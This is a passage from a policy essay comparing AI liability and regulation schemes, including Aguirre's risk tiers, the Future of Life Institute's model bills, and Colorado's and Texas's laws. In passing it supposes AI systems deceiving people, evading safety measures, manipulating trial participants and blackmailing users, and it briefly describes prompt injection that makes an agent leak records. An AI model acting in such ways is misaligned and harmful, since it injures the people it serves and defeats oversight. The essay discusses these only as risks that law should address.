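Aguirre would combine liability with five tiers of preventive duties. He thinks legislators could clarify liability quickly, while regulation takes years. He also thinks compliance with the regulations could later become the safe harbour.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
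| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that limits the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch nobody can remove |
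| RT-4 | Over $10^{27}$ operations in training, or $10^{20}$ a second when running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in RT-4 would last until an international agreement lifted the caps.

Aguirre considers a system strongly general if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks. It has strong autonomy if it can, or "can easily be made to", carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant oversight.

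In March 2025 he rated GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, which puts it in RT-1. He rated o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, as expert. He rated MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and Atari games, as both general and expert, so under his table a developer would have to register such a program with a national authority before training it.

The leading models of late 2026 meet all three tests. GPT-4 was already general enough and o3 expert enough, so only autonomy was in doubt. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AI systems automating increasingly large and difficult tasks. They have mostly outgrown an older benchmark from METR, an evaluation group, that measured the length of tasks they could complete half the time. If the coding agent in the hypothetical software firm runs on one of these models, it belongs in RT-3.

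The shop chat and the triage assistant probably belong there too, because they use the same model, and the software firm has shown how easy it is to make that model autonomous. A shop could reply that the tier should depend on its finished product, which has no tools and can only answer questions. That product would be general and expert but passive, which would put it in RT-2. Aguirre's table refers to both "AI" and "model", so it doesn't settle whether the tier depends on the model or the product, and a shop's costs would depend heavily on the answer.

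If the scan reader matched a radiologist, it would be in RT-1, and the duties attached to it would depend on its use. If it was worse, it would be in RT-0 and the scheme would impose no duties, even though it would miss more tumours. Medical law would have to address that risk.

Few language models are likely to stay long in RT-2, the middle of this scale. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one property tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable model may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. A developer that improves a general model can therefore expect to move almost directly from the light duties of RT-1 to the heaviest duties short of a ban.

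### Three levels of liability by compute

Nine months before Aguirre's essay, *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) proposed a simpler scale to the US Senate. The report came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. It recommended strict liability for developing a general-purpose system with more than about $10^{25}$ operations of training compute, or one of equivalent capability. If a less advanced general system above about $10^{23}$ operations caused harm, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care. Specialised systems would stay under the law of their own field.

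DeepSeek-V3, at $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and GPT-3 would both fall in the middle level on compute alone. The scan reader would fall under medical law. Presuming negligence is a useful intermediate step because victims would not have to reconstruct what happened inside a company, and a careful developer could still win the case.

To stop developers from avoiding regulation by staying below a single threshold, the Institute suggested that meeting any one of several should be enough to require audits and licences. These included 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion tokens of training data. A footnote indicates that such combined thresholds apply generally where the document refers to the most advanced systems. If they also govern liability, the top level covers many more systems than the compute threshold alone suggests. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens,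 takes only $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations but uses more than seven times the threshold number of tokens. The Institute expected its compute threshold to cover fewer than ten systems at the time.

The proposal accepted use-based rules for most AI but argued that they are not enough for a system used by schools, hospitals, banks and armies and specialised for none of them, because nobody can easily tell which laws and authorities apply to it.

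### The model bills of July 2026

In July 2026 the Institute published two model bills for US states to adopt: the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The first makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The second applies existing product liability law to frontier models, so it can also cover a single death.

| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
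|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage | Harm that state product liability law covers |
| Must the claimant prove a defect? | No | Yes |
| Which developers? | Those that have done a training run above $10^{26}$ operations *and* have a frontier model | Those that have done such a run *or* have a frontier model |
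| Deployers | Exempt from liability under the act | Jointly and severally liable if they contributed |
| Clauses making customers cover the developer's liability | Void | Void |

Under both bills, a model counts as a frontier model only if it can perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis and planning. Almost any language model meets this requirement. GPT-3 could write a letter and draw up a simple plan in 2020. Breadth beyond two domains makes no difference to the definition, whereas the proposal to make liability rise with generality would need a way to measure degrees of generality.

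The model must also be capable of serious harm. The ARCH Act requires that it be capable of catastrophic harm. The product bill requires that, without meaningful human control, it could cause death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This condition will rarely decide an ARCH Act case, because the catastrophe that led to the case will already show that the model was capable of causing one.

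Both bills exclude models designed and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. The scan reader should qualify for this exclusion. The triage assistant would not, because its developer designed the underlying model for many tasks, even though the hospital uses it for only one.

A model's breadth matters under the ARCH Act because of how the Act counts harm. Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. Suppose a developer's models handle a billion conversations in a year, and one in ten million leads to a death. That makes 100 deaths, just enough for strict liability, even if they happened in different places and involved different uses. With 99, the families would have to rely on other law. A model with more uses has more ways to cause harm that counts toward the threshold.

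### Whom the bills would bind

The Institute's short summary of the ARCH Act, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes frontier models as ones trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If a legislature enacted that definition, the law would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. The bill itself applies the threshold to the developer. A single training run above it, even one that produced no released model, would expose a developer to strict liability for catastrophes caused by any of its frontier models, however little compute each one took to train.

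The text is the better version, because a large developer couldn't avoid liability by training its next model more efficiently. But a new company that had never crossed the compute threshold would be exempt from the act even if its model was just as capable, and more companies will be able to build such models below the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

The product bill sets no minimum compute because of the word "or" in its definition of a developer, so a startup with a small chatbot could count as a frontier developer. The Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), describes the bill as limited to models trained with $10^{26}$ operations and assures startups that they are not covered. It also states that liability falls only on frontier developers, but then lists deployers among those who can be jointly and severally liable. The bill's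 definition of a deployer includes someone who uses a model for their own purposes, such as a person with a chatbot at home, so a legislator who read only the summary would greatly underestimate how many people the bill affects.

In the triage case, a patient injured by a defective model could sue the hospital under the product bill for the full loss if the hospital's conduct had contributed to the injury. The hospital could then claim a share from the developer, and the court would consider how much each had contributed and what each knew about the risks. The hospital would owe nothing under the ARCH Act, but the patient could still sue it for negligence under existing law.

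Both bills would void indemnity clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the developer's losses. Otherwise, a developer could put such a clause in its standard terms and leave a shop or a small integrator to pay judgments against the developer. The Institute says that frontier developers routinely shift liability in this way to customers who have little ability to test the model. Both bills would also prevent users from signing away their claims in advance.

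### Altered models and open weights

A developer might argue that somebody else changed its model. Under the product bill, this defence works only if the developer proves that the change was a "substantial alteration" and that it caused the harm. A substantial alteration is one that materially changes the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count, so a hospital that adapted the model to its own records would not become the manufacturer. A change also doesn't count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable it. People regularly strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so developers of those models could rarely use the defence when that happened.

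The ARCH Act makes a developer that releases a model's weights strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment or derivative of the model. The act's general rule covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, with no five-year limit and no requirement of foreseeability. A court would have to decide whether the open-weight clause replaces the general rule for open models or adds to it. If it replaces the rule, developers of open models would face less liability than developers of closed ones, although the clause appears to burden them more. If it adds to the rule, the five-year limit may have little effect.

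No state has to adopt either bill, and the recent record suggests that few will adopt the ARCH Act in this form. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had made little progress through June 2026. States had instead passed more modest laws that resemble what the industry already does.

### Dangers that don't depend on the intended use

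The best argument for attaching liability to the model is that some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a system that evaluates job candidates with the general model underneath it. The hiring system is risky because of what an employer does with it. But during training, before anyone deploys it, the model could acquire an ability to deceive people or get around safety measures. Somebody could also steal it and use it to help build a weapon. Companies may also run their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, and a rule about products on the market would not cover those models.

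In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil adds a reason for making this liability strict. Negligence cases usually examine how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. If an AI company runs all the standard tests and someone then gets around its safeguards to run a massive scam, Weil thinks the company is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Strict liability would make the company consider whether to release the model at all.

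These arguments show why a rule based only on use would miss something important. But they support making dangerous capabilities, which narrow models can also have, the trigger for liability more than they support using breadth. Breadth matters here mainly because it makes a model's dangers harder to foresee.

### The risk of deterring useful breadth

Critics object that strict liability will stop companies from releasing useful general models. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its harms, the developer can pay for the harms and pass the cost on through higher prices. If a subscription is worth $200 to each customer and causes $5 of expected harm, the company can charge $5 more and hardly anyone will cancel. Liability would seriously slow development only where the expected harm approached the benefit, which is where society should want caution.

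Weil's reply works well for a company that sells access to its model, but much less well for a developer that collects only a small part of the benefit. A company that gives away an open-weight model may help thousands of businesses and earn nothing from most of them, but under the ARCH Act it could owe billions for a single misuse. It might sensibly withhold a model whose benefits far exceeded its harms. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, reports a similar concern that stricter liability could deter smaller firms, but finds no conclusive evidence for it.

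Aguirre would accept some of this deterrence, because he wants companies to move towards narrow or passive tools. He thinks people would lose little, since some of the most capable systems are already narrow. That may be true of protein folding, but it is less convincing for the coding agent, which is useful largely because it can read a customer's complaint, find the bug and fix it.

### Losses too large to pay

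A developer can't pay damages greater than everything it owns, so liability gives it no reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, damages at the ARCH Act's threshold of 100 deaths would be $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay. Damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. Strict liability can therefore discourage disasters near the threshold, but it is least effective against the extreme risks that its supporters cite most often.

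Weil would deal with this by making companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A court would award them compensation, plus punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe a similar system could have caused. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, punitive damages of $10 billion each would cover the full expected loss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $1 trillion, and the method would fail. Courts would also need a credible way to estimate the cost of a disaster that hadn't happened.

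Neither model bill provides for such damages or requires developers to carry insurance. The ARCH Act applies only after a catastrophe, so it does not cover the most informative near misses.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry so that victims can be compensated quickly, according to Kierans and colleagues. They suggest that AI companies might accept strict safety documentation in exchange for a similar cap. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it would help compensate victims but do little to prevent harm. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows which rules would make frontier AI safe.

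Aguirre's more modest answer relies on personal liability and on court orders to halt dangerous work. He concedes that liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, for which he wants licensing and hard caps on compute. This concession weakens the case for treating strict liability as a substitute for regulation. The Institute's summary of the product bill presents its own, milder proposal as such a substitute.

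### Narrow models with dangerous abilities

The bills also leave out some hazardous models because they are narrow. The drug-design model that proposed the nerve agent VX might qualify for the single-task exclusion, and the ARCH Act would not cover its developers anyway unless they had done an enormous training run. Aguirre writes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but he makes no such exception in his liability rules, which still give narrow systems a safe harbour.

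The Institute's 2024 recommendations went further, calling for secure testing of any system that could pose a chemical or biological threat and for restrictions on using dangerous research data to train narrow models. For these hazards, preventive duties probably matter more than liability, because a small laboratory could not pay for the damage caused by an epidemic.

Supporters of the bills can also fairly reply that the developer of a broad model pays no damages unless the model harms someone. This answers the worry that developers of harmless models would be penalized for breadth, but it doesn't justify exempting narrow models. A legislature could delete the two-domain test and the single-task exclusion, and apply the same rule to any model that killed a hundred people. But a fleet of driverless cars could kill a hundred people in a year and still be much safer than the human drivers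 it replaced, and its maker would then face a regime meant for catastrophes. Naming the hazardous fields, such as virology, would avoid this problem, but the law would then cover only hazards that legislators had already thought of.

### Responsibility that rises with autonomy

The think tank Interface proposes a scale based mainly on autonomy. It sorts AI agents into five levels according to who decides when and how the agent acts, how broad its functions are, and what it can access. The proposal borrows from two British laws on automated vehicles. Under those laws, responsibility moves from the person in the car to the companies behind it once the car drives itself. An insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

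At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. Responsibility begins to move to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with little human involvement, and the companies that built it bear more of the loss. Strict liability might be appropriate at level 5. It might also be appropriate at level 4 if built-in checks, such as approval of the agent's plans, did not reduce the risk enough.

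This scale separates deployments that Aguirre's tiers may treat alike. A coding agent with free access to a live network would rank near the top. The triage assistant would rank much lower if a nurse had to approve every recommendation, even though both use the same model. Developers would also have a reason to add approval steps, because better human control would reduce their liability. The product bill gives them a similar incentive because it lets courts consider whether a model's controls suited its level of autonomy when deciding if the model is defective. A model working with a person might need approval for each action, while one working alone might need clear limits and a practical way to stop it.

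Autonomy, however, depends on more than the model, so it is difficult to measure and a customer can change it. If the software firm turns off the approval step to save time, its agent moves up the scale, and a rule that assigned liability automatically by level would shift it to the developer because of the firm's own decision. Interface recognises this danger and would keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and supervising it, even at level 5.

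A system with little autonomy can still be dangerous. A chatbot with no tools could give a terrorist the instructions for a biological weapon. The terrorist would fully control what happened next, so a scale based on control would place most of the liability on someone who could never pay it. Autonomy is a good guide to how a developer and a user should share the loss when an agent acts badly by itself, but it does not reliably show how much harm a model can help a person do.

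## Rules that attach duties to use

A use-based rule attaches duties to what somebody does with a model, however general or autonomous the model is. For example, Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, governs "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking or other output that somebody uses in a decision about a person.

### From a list of purposes to a fine

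Suppose an employer in Denver uses AI to rank 400 applicants for a job and interviews the top 20.

A use-based rule starts with a list of sensitive purposes that legislators write in advance. Colorado's list has seven: education, employment (including hiring), housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services.

The employer then has to classify its own deployment. The act applies only if the tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. A ranking that determines who gets an interview clearly qualifies, while a program that tidies up the wording of rejection letters doesn't.

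The employer's duties follow from that classification. It must give notice that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct factual errors in their data and ask a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must look at the evidence instead of deferring to the software. The developer must give the employer documentation of the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for using and monitoring it.

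Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and a business usually gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If the employer explained nothing to the 380 people it turned away, and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $7.6 million. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The state will therefore have to rely heavily on complaints and on businesses policing themselves.

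No business has had to comply yet, because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the older act on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk says the new act leaves out the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the start, as *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted when Polis signed the new act. On 20 November, though, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still advised businesses to prepare for 1 January.

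### How much influence counts

Classification is the hardest of these steps. Suppose a second employer gives an AI score 30% of the weight in its hiring decisions, an interview 50%, and references 20%. Colorado's act applies because the score is a real factor and affects who gets the job. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on 1 January 2027, apply only where software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with the other evidence, and has the authority to decide differently. With a competent hiring manager, this employer would therefore fall outside California's rules. HB 1709, a Texas bill from the same period as Colorado's first act, would have applied only if the AI outweighed every other factor, and here the interview outweighs it.

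A low threshold covers many tools that do little harm, but a high one gives employers a reason to hire someone just to approve whatever the software suggests. California therefore specifies what the human reviewer must do.

Colorado's threshold for when its act applies to a tool is still in dispute. In August 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules and asked the public to help choose between two tests. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, warned that the choice will determine whether the act covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow a presumption of material influence in the October draft. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules.

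### Five tiers of use

Colorado's act divides deployments into those that carry its duties and those that don't. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an opinion article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, proposes five tiers instead, with heavier duties for riskier uses.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General consumer interaction | Open-ended chat, creative writing | Disclosure that it is AI, a published use policy, guardrails against riskier uses, a way to report bad answers |
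| 2. Low-risk assistance | Drafting, summarising | Simple disclosure, basic care with data |
| 3. Decisions about individuals | Screening job applicants or benefit claims | Documented risk assessment, human oversight, a record of the model's origins and tests |
| 4. Safety-critical uses | Clinical advice, running infrastructure | Testing for the specific use, continuous monitoring, incident reports, sometimes prior authorisation |
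| 5. Hazardous dual-use functions | Faking voiceprints to defeat security checks | Licensed facilities and verified operators only; a ban where the main purpose is unlawful |

The article proposes enforcing these duties through app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers, where AI reaches people and money. This is a sensible way to deal with small enforcement budgets, since there are far fewer app stores than apps.

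Under this template, the hypothetical shop's chat goes in one of the bottom two tiers, and the shop would have to do little beyond telling customers that they are talking to a machine. The triage assistant and the scan reader both go in the fourth tier, so the hospital would need evidence that each works at its own task, and skill at other tasks would not count. This requirement is an advantage over Aguirre's tiers, which would impose no duties on a scan reader that was worse than a radiologist.

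The coding agent is harder to classify. Writing software is ordinary office work, which suggests the second tier. But the agent works on a live network, and if that network runs a power station, the fourth tier fits better. If somebody tells the agent to look for ways into other companies' systems, it may belong in the fifth. A programmer could move it through all three tiers in an afternoon by changing its instructions. A regulator who classified the deployment when the firm bought the agent would have accounted for only the first of these uses.

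### Texas: from uses to intentions

Texas legislators began with a plan much like Colorado's. HB 1709, the first version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, listed decisions in 13 areas, including parole, utilities and voting. Businesses that used AI in those decisions would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination and write an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced the bill in December 2024, and according to Fisher Phillips it never got out of committee.

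Capriglione then sponsored a replacement with the same title, which the Texas Legislature passed as HB 149. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Moore & Van Allen points out that the law has no category of high-risk AI and doesn't connect its duties to jobs, housing, lending or health care. It mainly bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, including to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate.

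If the Denver employer moved to Texas and its ranking tool rejected women twice as often as equally qualified men, HB 149 would not apply unless the employer intended this, though older discrimination law might. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected, but few businesses are likely to pay them. Ferraro and Saber (2025) expect the act to lead to punishment for few companies but expose many to investigation, because the attorney general can demand information about a system after a consumer complains.

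Capriglione told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Colorado regulates high-risk uses while Texas responds to misuse. People who say "regulate use" can mean either. Some want preventive duties for everyone who uses AI for a listed purpose. Others want the authorities to punish harmful conduct, whether or not it involves AI, and leave everybody else alone. The policy writer Dean Ball drew this distinction in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) and preferred the second approach. Texas's HB 149 is close to that approach, although it applies specifically to AI.

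| Case | Five-tier template | Colorado's act | Texas's HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chat | Tier 1 or 2 | Outside: routine customer service | Bans on harmful intentions only |
| Triage assistant | Tier 4 | Mostly outside: hospitals under the federal health privacy law owe patients only a general notice | Hospital must tell patients that it uses AI |
| Coding agent | Tier 2, 4 or 5 | Outside: makes no decision about a consumer | Bans on harmful intentions only |
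| Scan reader | Tier 4 | Mostly outside, for the same reason; medical devices under federal oversight have a separate exemption | Hospital must tell patients that it uses AI |

Health care is on Colorado's list, but the act's main duties would not apply in any of the four cases. The hospital exemptions are defensible because other laws already govern hospitals and medical devices. But someone who read only the list would badly misjudge whom the act protects.

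### The tool and the person who misuses it

Writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that legislators have historically put duties on browsers and websites, not on the protocols that carry web pages and email. Similarly, he says, people who attack someone with a hammer go to prison, but no special law governs how hammers are made. He also argues that rules about models would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, without adding to the existing prohibition on fraud. He would rather train prosecutors to use existing law.

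The firm's investments give it an interest in this conclusion, but its argument still deserves an answer. The hammer is a weak example because the law also covers how companies make hammers. If a defective head flies off and hits a bystander, the manufacturer can be liable under product liability law. The comparison with an email protocol is also weak, because a chatbot can write the message as well as carry it. And prison is a poor deterrent for somebody willing to die in the attack.

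Perault's concern for small companies is also a reason to oppose a law like Colorado's. The act has no size exemption and applies to nonprofits, so a charity with ten employees that uses AI to rank housing applicants must give them the same notices as a large landlord. His argument supports punishing harmful conduct much better than it supports imposing duties on listed uses.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor can (quoted in Willison, 2024). He says that if creators were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools. He would regulate applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

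Howard is right that no developer can guarantee this, but negligence law requires only reasonable care. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for misuse and close accounts. His objection is stronger against strict liability of the kind in the ARCH Act, and stronger still for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back after release. But that also gives the developer a reason to be more careful before releasing them.

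### The same output in different hands

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. An email asking a colleague to open an attachment may be ordinary office work or the start of a cyberattack, depending on what is in the attachment. A developer could train the model to refuse to write such emails, but it would then mostly be refusing honest people. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email filters.

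The argument is convincing for email. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are honest, refusing them all blocks 999 people to inconvenience one criminal, who can write the email himself. The argument becomes less convincing as the honest share falls and the possible damage grows. Very few people have a good reason to ask for step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent, and a single success could kill thousands. Context still matters a little here, but a developer needs little of it to see that the model should refuse.

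Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to regulation, observing that one model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, each with its own dangers. Children's stories raise questions about suitable content, while legal drafts may contain invented citations. They argue that a rule for the model is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because it has to ignore these differences and rely on technical properties such as size and compute.

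In their view, regulators who instead target uses should look at the whole "risk chain" behind a harm, including the parts that don't involve AI. In a phone scam that uses a cloned voice, the chain might include the phone company that carries the call and the bank that sends the money. This improves on an ordinary list of uses because it includes companies that can help prevent the harm, such as a bank that can delay a suspicious payment, rather than relying on scammers to file risk assessments.

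Different uses of a general model can still share a danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an AI agent into obeying an attacker. A model easily fooled in this way could leak a shop's customer records and a hospital's patient records. Fixing the weakness once at the source would be better than asking every customer to discover it separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety depends heavily on the systems around a model, but conclude that the law should regulate the company that builds and runs those systems.

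### Uses that nobody listed

A list of purposes can only include those its drafters foresaw. Jérémie Harris, who advises governments on AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT. In his testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he compared regulating them one by one to "whac-a-mole", and thought it would fail especially for the most extreme risks. Testing a model before release has the same problem, and an article in Fortune (2026) proposes continuous evaluation in the real world instead. The difficulty of predicting uses therefore doesn't give either side much of an advantage.

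Colorado's list of important decisions doesn't cover a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot, because nobody in that conversation is deciding about a job or a loan. So in 2026 the legislature passed a second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page explains that operators of conversational AI must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for conversations about suicide. These duties apply whatever the user talks about, so they attach more to a type of product than to a use.

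The *IEEE Spectrum* template avoids this gap by giving open-ended chat its own tier. But the duties in that tier are light, and a developer could meet all of them even if its model gives dangerous medical advice whenever someone asks.

A list of uses also does little to address dangers that arise in training, such as a model's tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the users expected to manage such a risk might be its victims. It makes little sense, for example, to require a risk assessment from a user whom the system is blackmailing.

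Lists can also cover too much. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, an employee turned on his phone's camera and asked the model to guess his mood, which it did. The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asked whether ChatGPT had just become illegal in European offices and schools, since anyone there could make the same request.

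ChatGPT itself would probably be legal for a company to buy, because the ban covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose" and nobody supplies ChatGPT to read employees' faces. But the ban also covers use, so a manager who photographed an employee and asked ChatGPT whether she looked unhappy might break the law. An inspector could not detect this by checking which software the company had installed.

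Ball also thinks the ban makes no sense, because a person may lawfully guess someone's mood from their face. This overlooks the difference between a manager glancing at one employee and software watching every face in a call centre all day. Legislators could ban constant emotional monitoring by any method, which would be a rule about conduct of the kind Ball prefers.

Ball wrote the piece partly to rebut Sam Hammond, a policy analyst who had argued that rules on use often apply more broadly than rules on a specific technology. Hammond replied in the comments that the example proved his point. He agreed that rules about conduct would be better than the EU's approach, but said this was no argument against using compute to select a few frontier developers for oversight.

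### What a deployer can find out

Even when a use is clearly on the list, the business responsible may know little about the model. Colorado's act exempts general chat tools if nobody sells, configures or intends them for important decisions and their use policy forbids such use. A small employer might ignore that policy, paste 50 CVs into a public chatbot and ask for the best five. Because the employer intends to use the answer in hiring, the exemption no longer seems to apply, and the employer must give the applicants notices and explanations. The chatbot's developer doesn't have to give the employer documentation, because that duty applies only where the developer sold or configured the tool for such decisions.

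Blaming the employer for breaking the terms is reasonable, but a developer can escape most of the act by adding one sentence to its use policy, whether or not it tries to stop people from ranking CVs. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, the August draft rules extend obligations to "midstream" developers, who come between the original developer and the deployer. This should help employers who buy a hiring product from an integrator, but not the employer who uses the public chatbot.

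Even good documentation has limits. Colorado requires the person who reconsiders a decision to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the software's output. A bank can list the principal factors behind a traditional credit score, such as missed payments. But a language model asked why it ranked one applicant above another will produce a plausible reason, and that reason may not be the real one. Wang and colleagues criticise a New Mexico bill for the same mistake, since it demanded the "factors in the data" behind an output from models that don't work that way. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that HB 1709 would have made ordinary businesses answer technical questions that AI researchers struggle with.

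### The cost to every adopter

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating use can cost more than regulating models because many more people have to comply. People often assume that regulating use is the lighter option because it leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If a model rule cost each of ten developers $20 million a year, the total would be $200 million. A use rule that cost $4,000 per deployment would reach the same total at 50,000 deployments, and a large economy could easily have more than that in hiring alone.

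They also expect some businesses to avoid AI rather than do the paperwork, and others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. A general technology does most of its good when ordinary employees find their own uses for it, so both reactions would sacrifice much of that benefit, a loss that compliance budgets would not include.

Their main example, Texas's HB 1709, is less convincing than the general argument. They imagine a small business that might have to write an impact assessment because it advertises a job on social media, where the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert and so affects access to employment. But the bill exempted small businesses. A larger employer might have had to write one, because the algorithm could outweigh every other factor in the narrow decision about who sees the advert. Their other example, an employer who drafts a job description with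 a language model, is weaker still, because a person decides what to publish and the AI would rarely outweigh that person's judgement. The bill also let one assessment cover several comparable systems, and accepted assessments written for other laws if they were similar enough.

Nobody has good figures for what these rules cost. Crenshaw objects that Colorado's Department of Law published no quantitative cost estimate for its draft rules, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which a business can't rely on in court.

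Colorado has made its AI law cheaper to comply with, mainly by removing preventive duties. An employer no longer has to check whether a hiring tool discriminates before using it, and can wait until a rejected applicant asks for the decision to be reconsidered. This will save careful employers some money, but an applicant who doesn't suspect anything is wrong has little reason to ask.

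## Who can prevent harm at the lowest cost

Colorado puts most of its duties on the businesses that use AI, while the ARCH Act would make the developer pay. Economists who study accident law would compare what each would have to spend to prevent the same harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that tort law, besides doing justice, should minimise the total cost of accidents. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's (1998) summary, that total includes the harm, the precautions against it, administering claims and insurance. On this view, responsibility belongs with the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

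Courts already compare costs in some negligence cases. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ is the loss. A court that applies this test has to estimate all three. Calabresi and Hirschoff argued for a strict liability test instead, under which the court only decides who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. This is a useful shortcut for AI. A judge may have no idea what it costs to retrain a model, but can still see that the developer knows more about it than a shop does.

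### A flaw that a thousand deployers share

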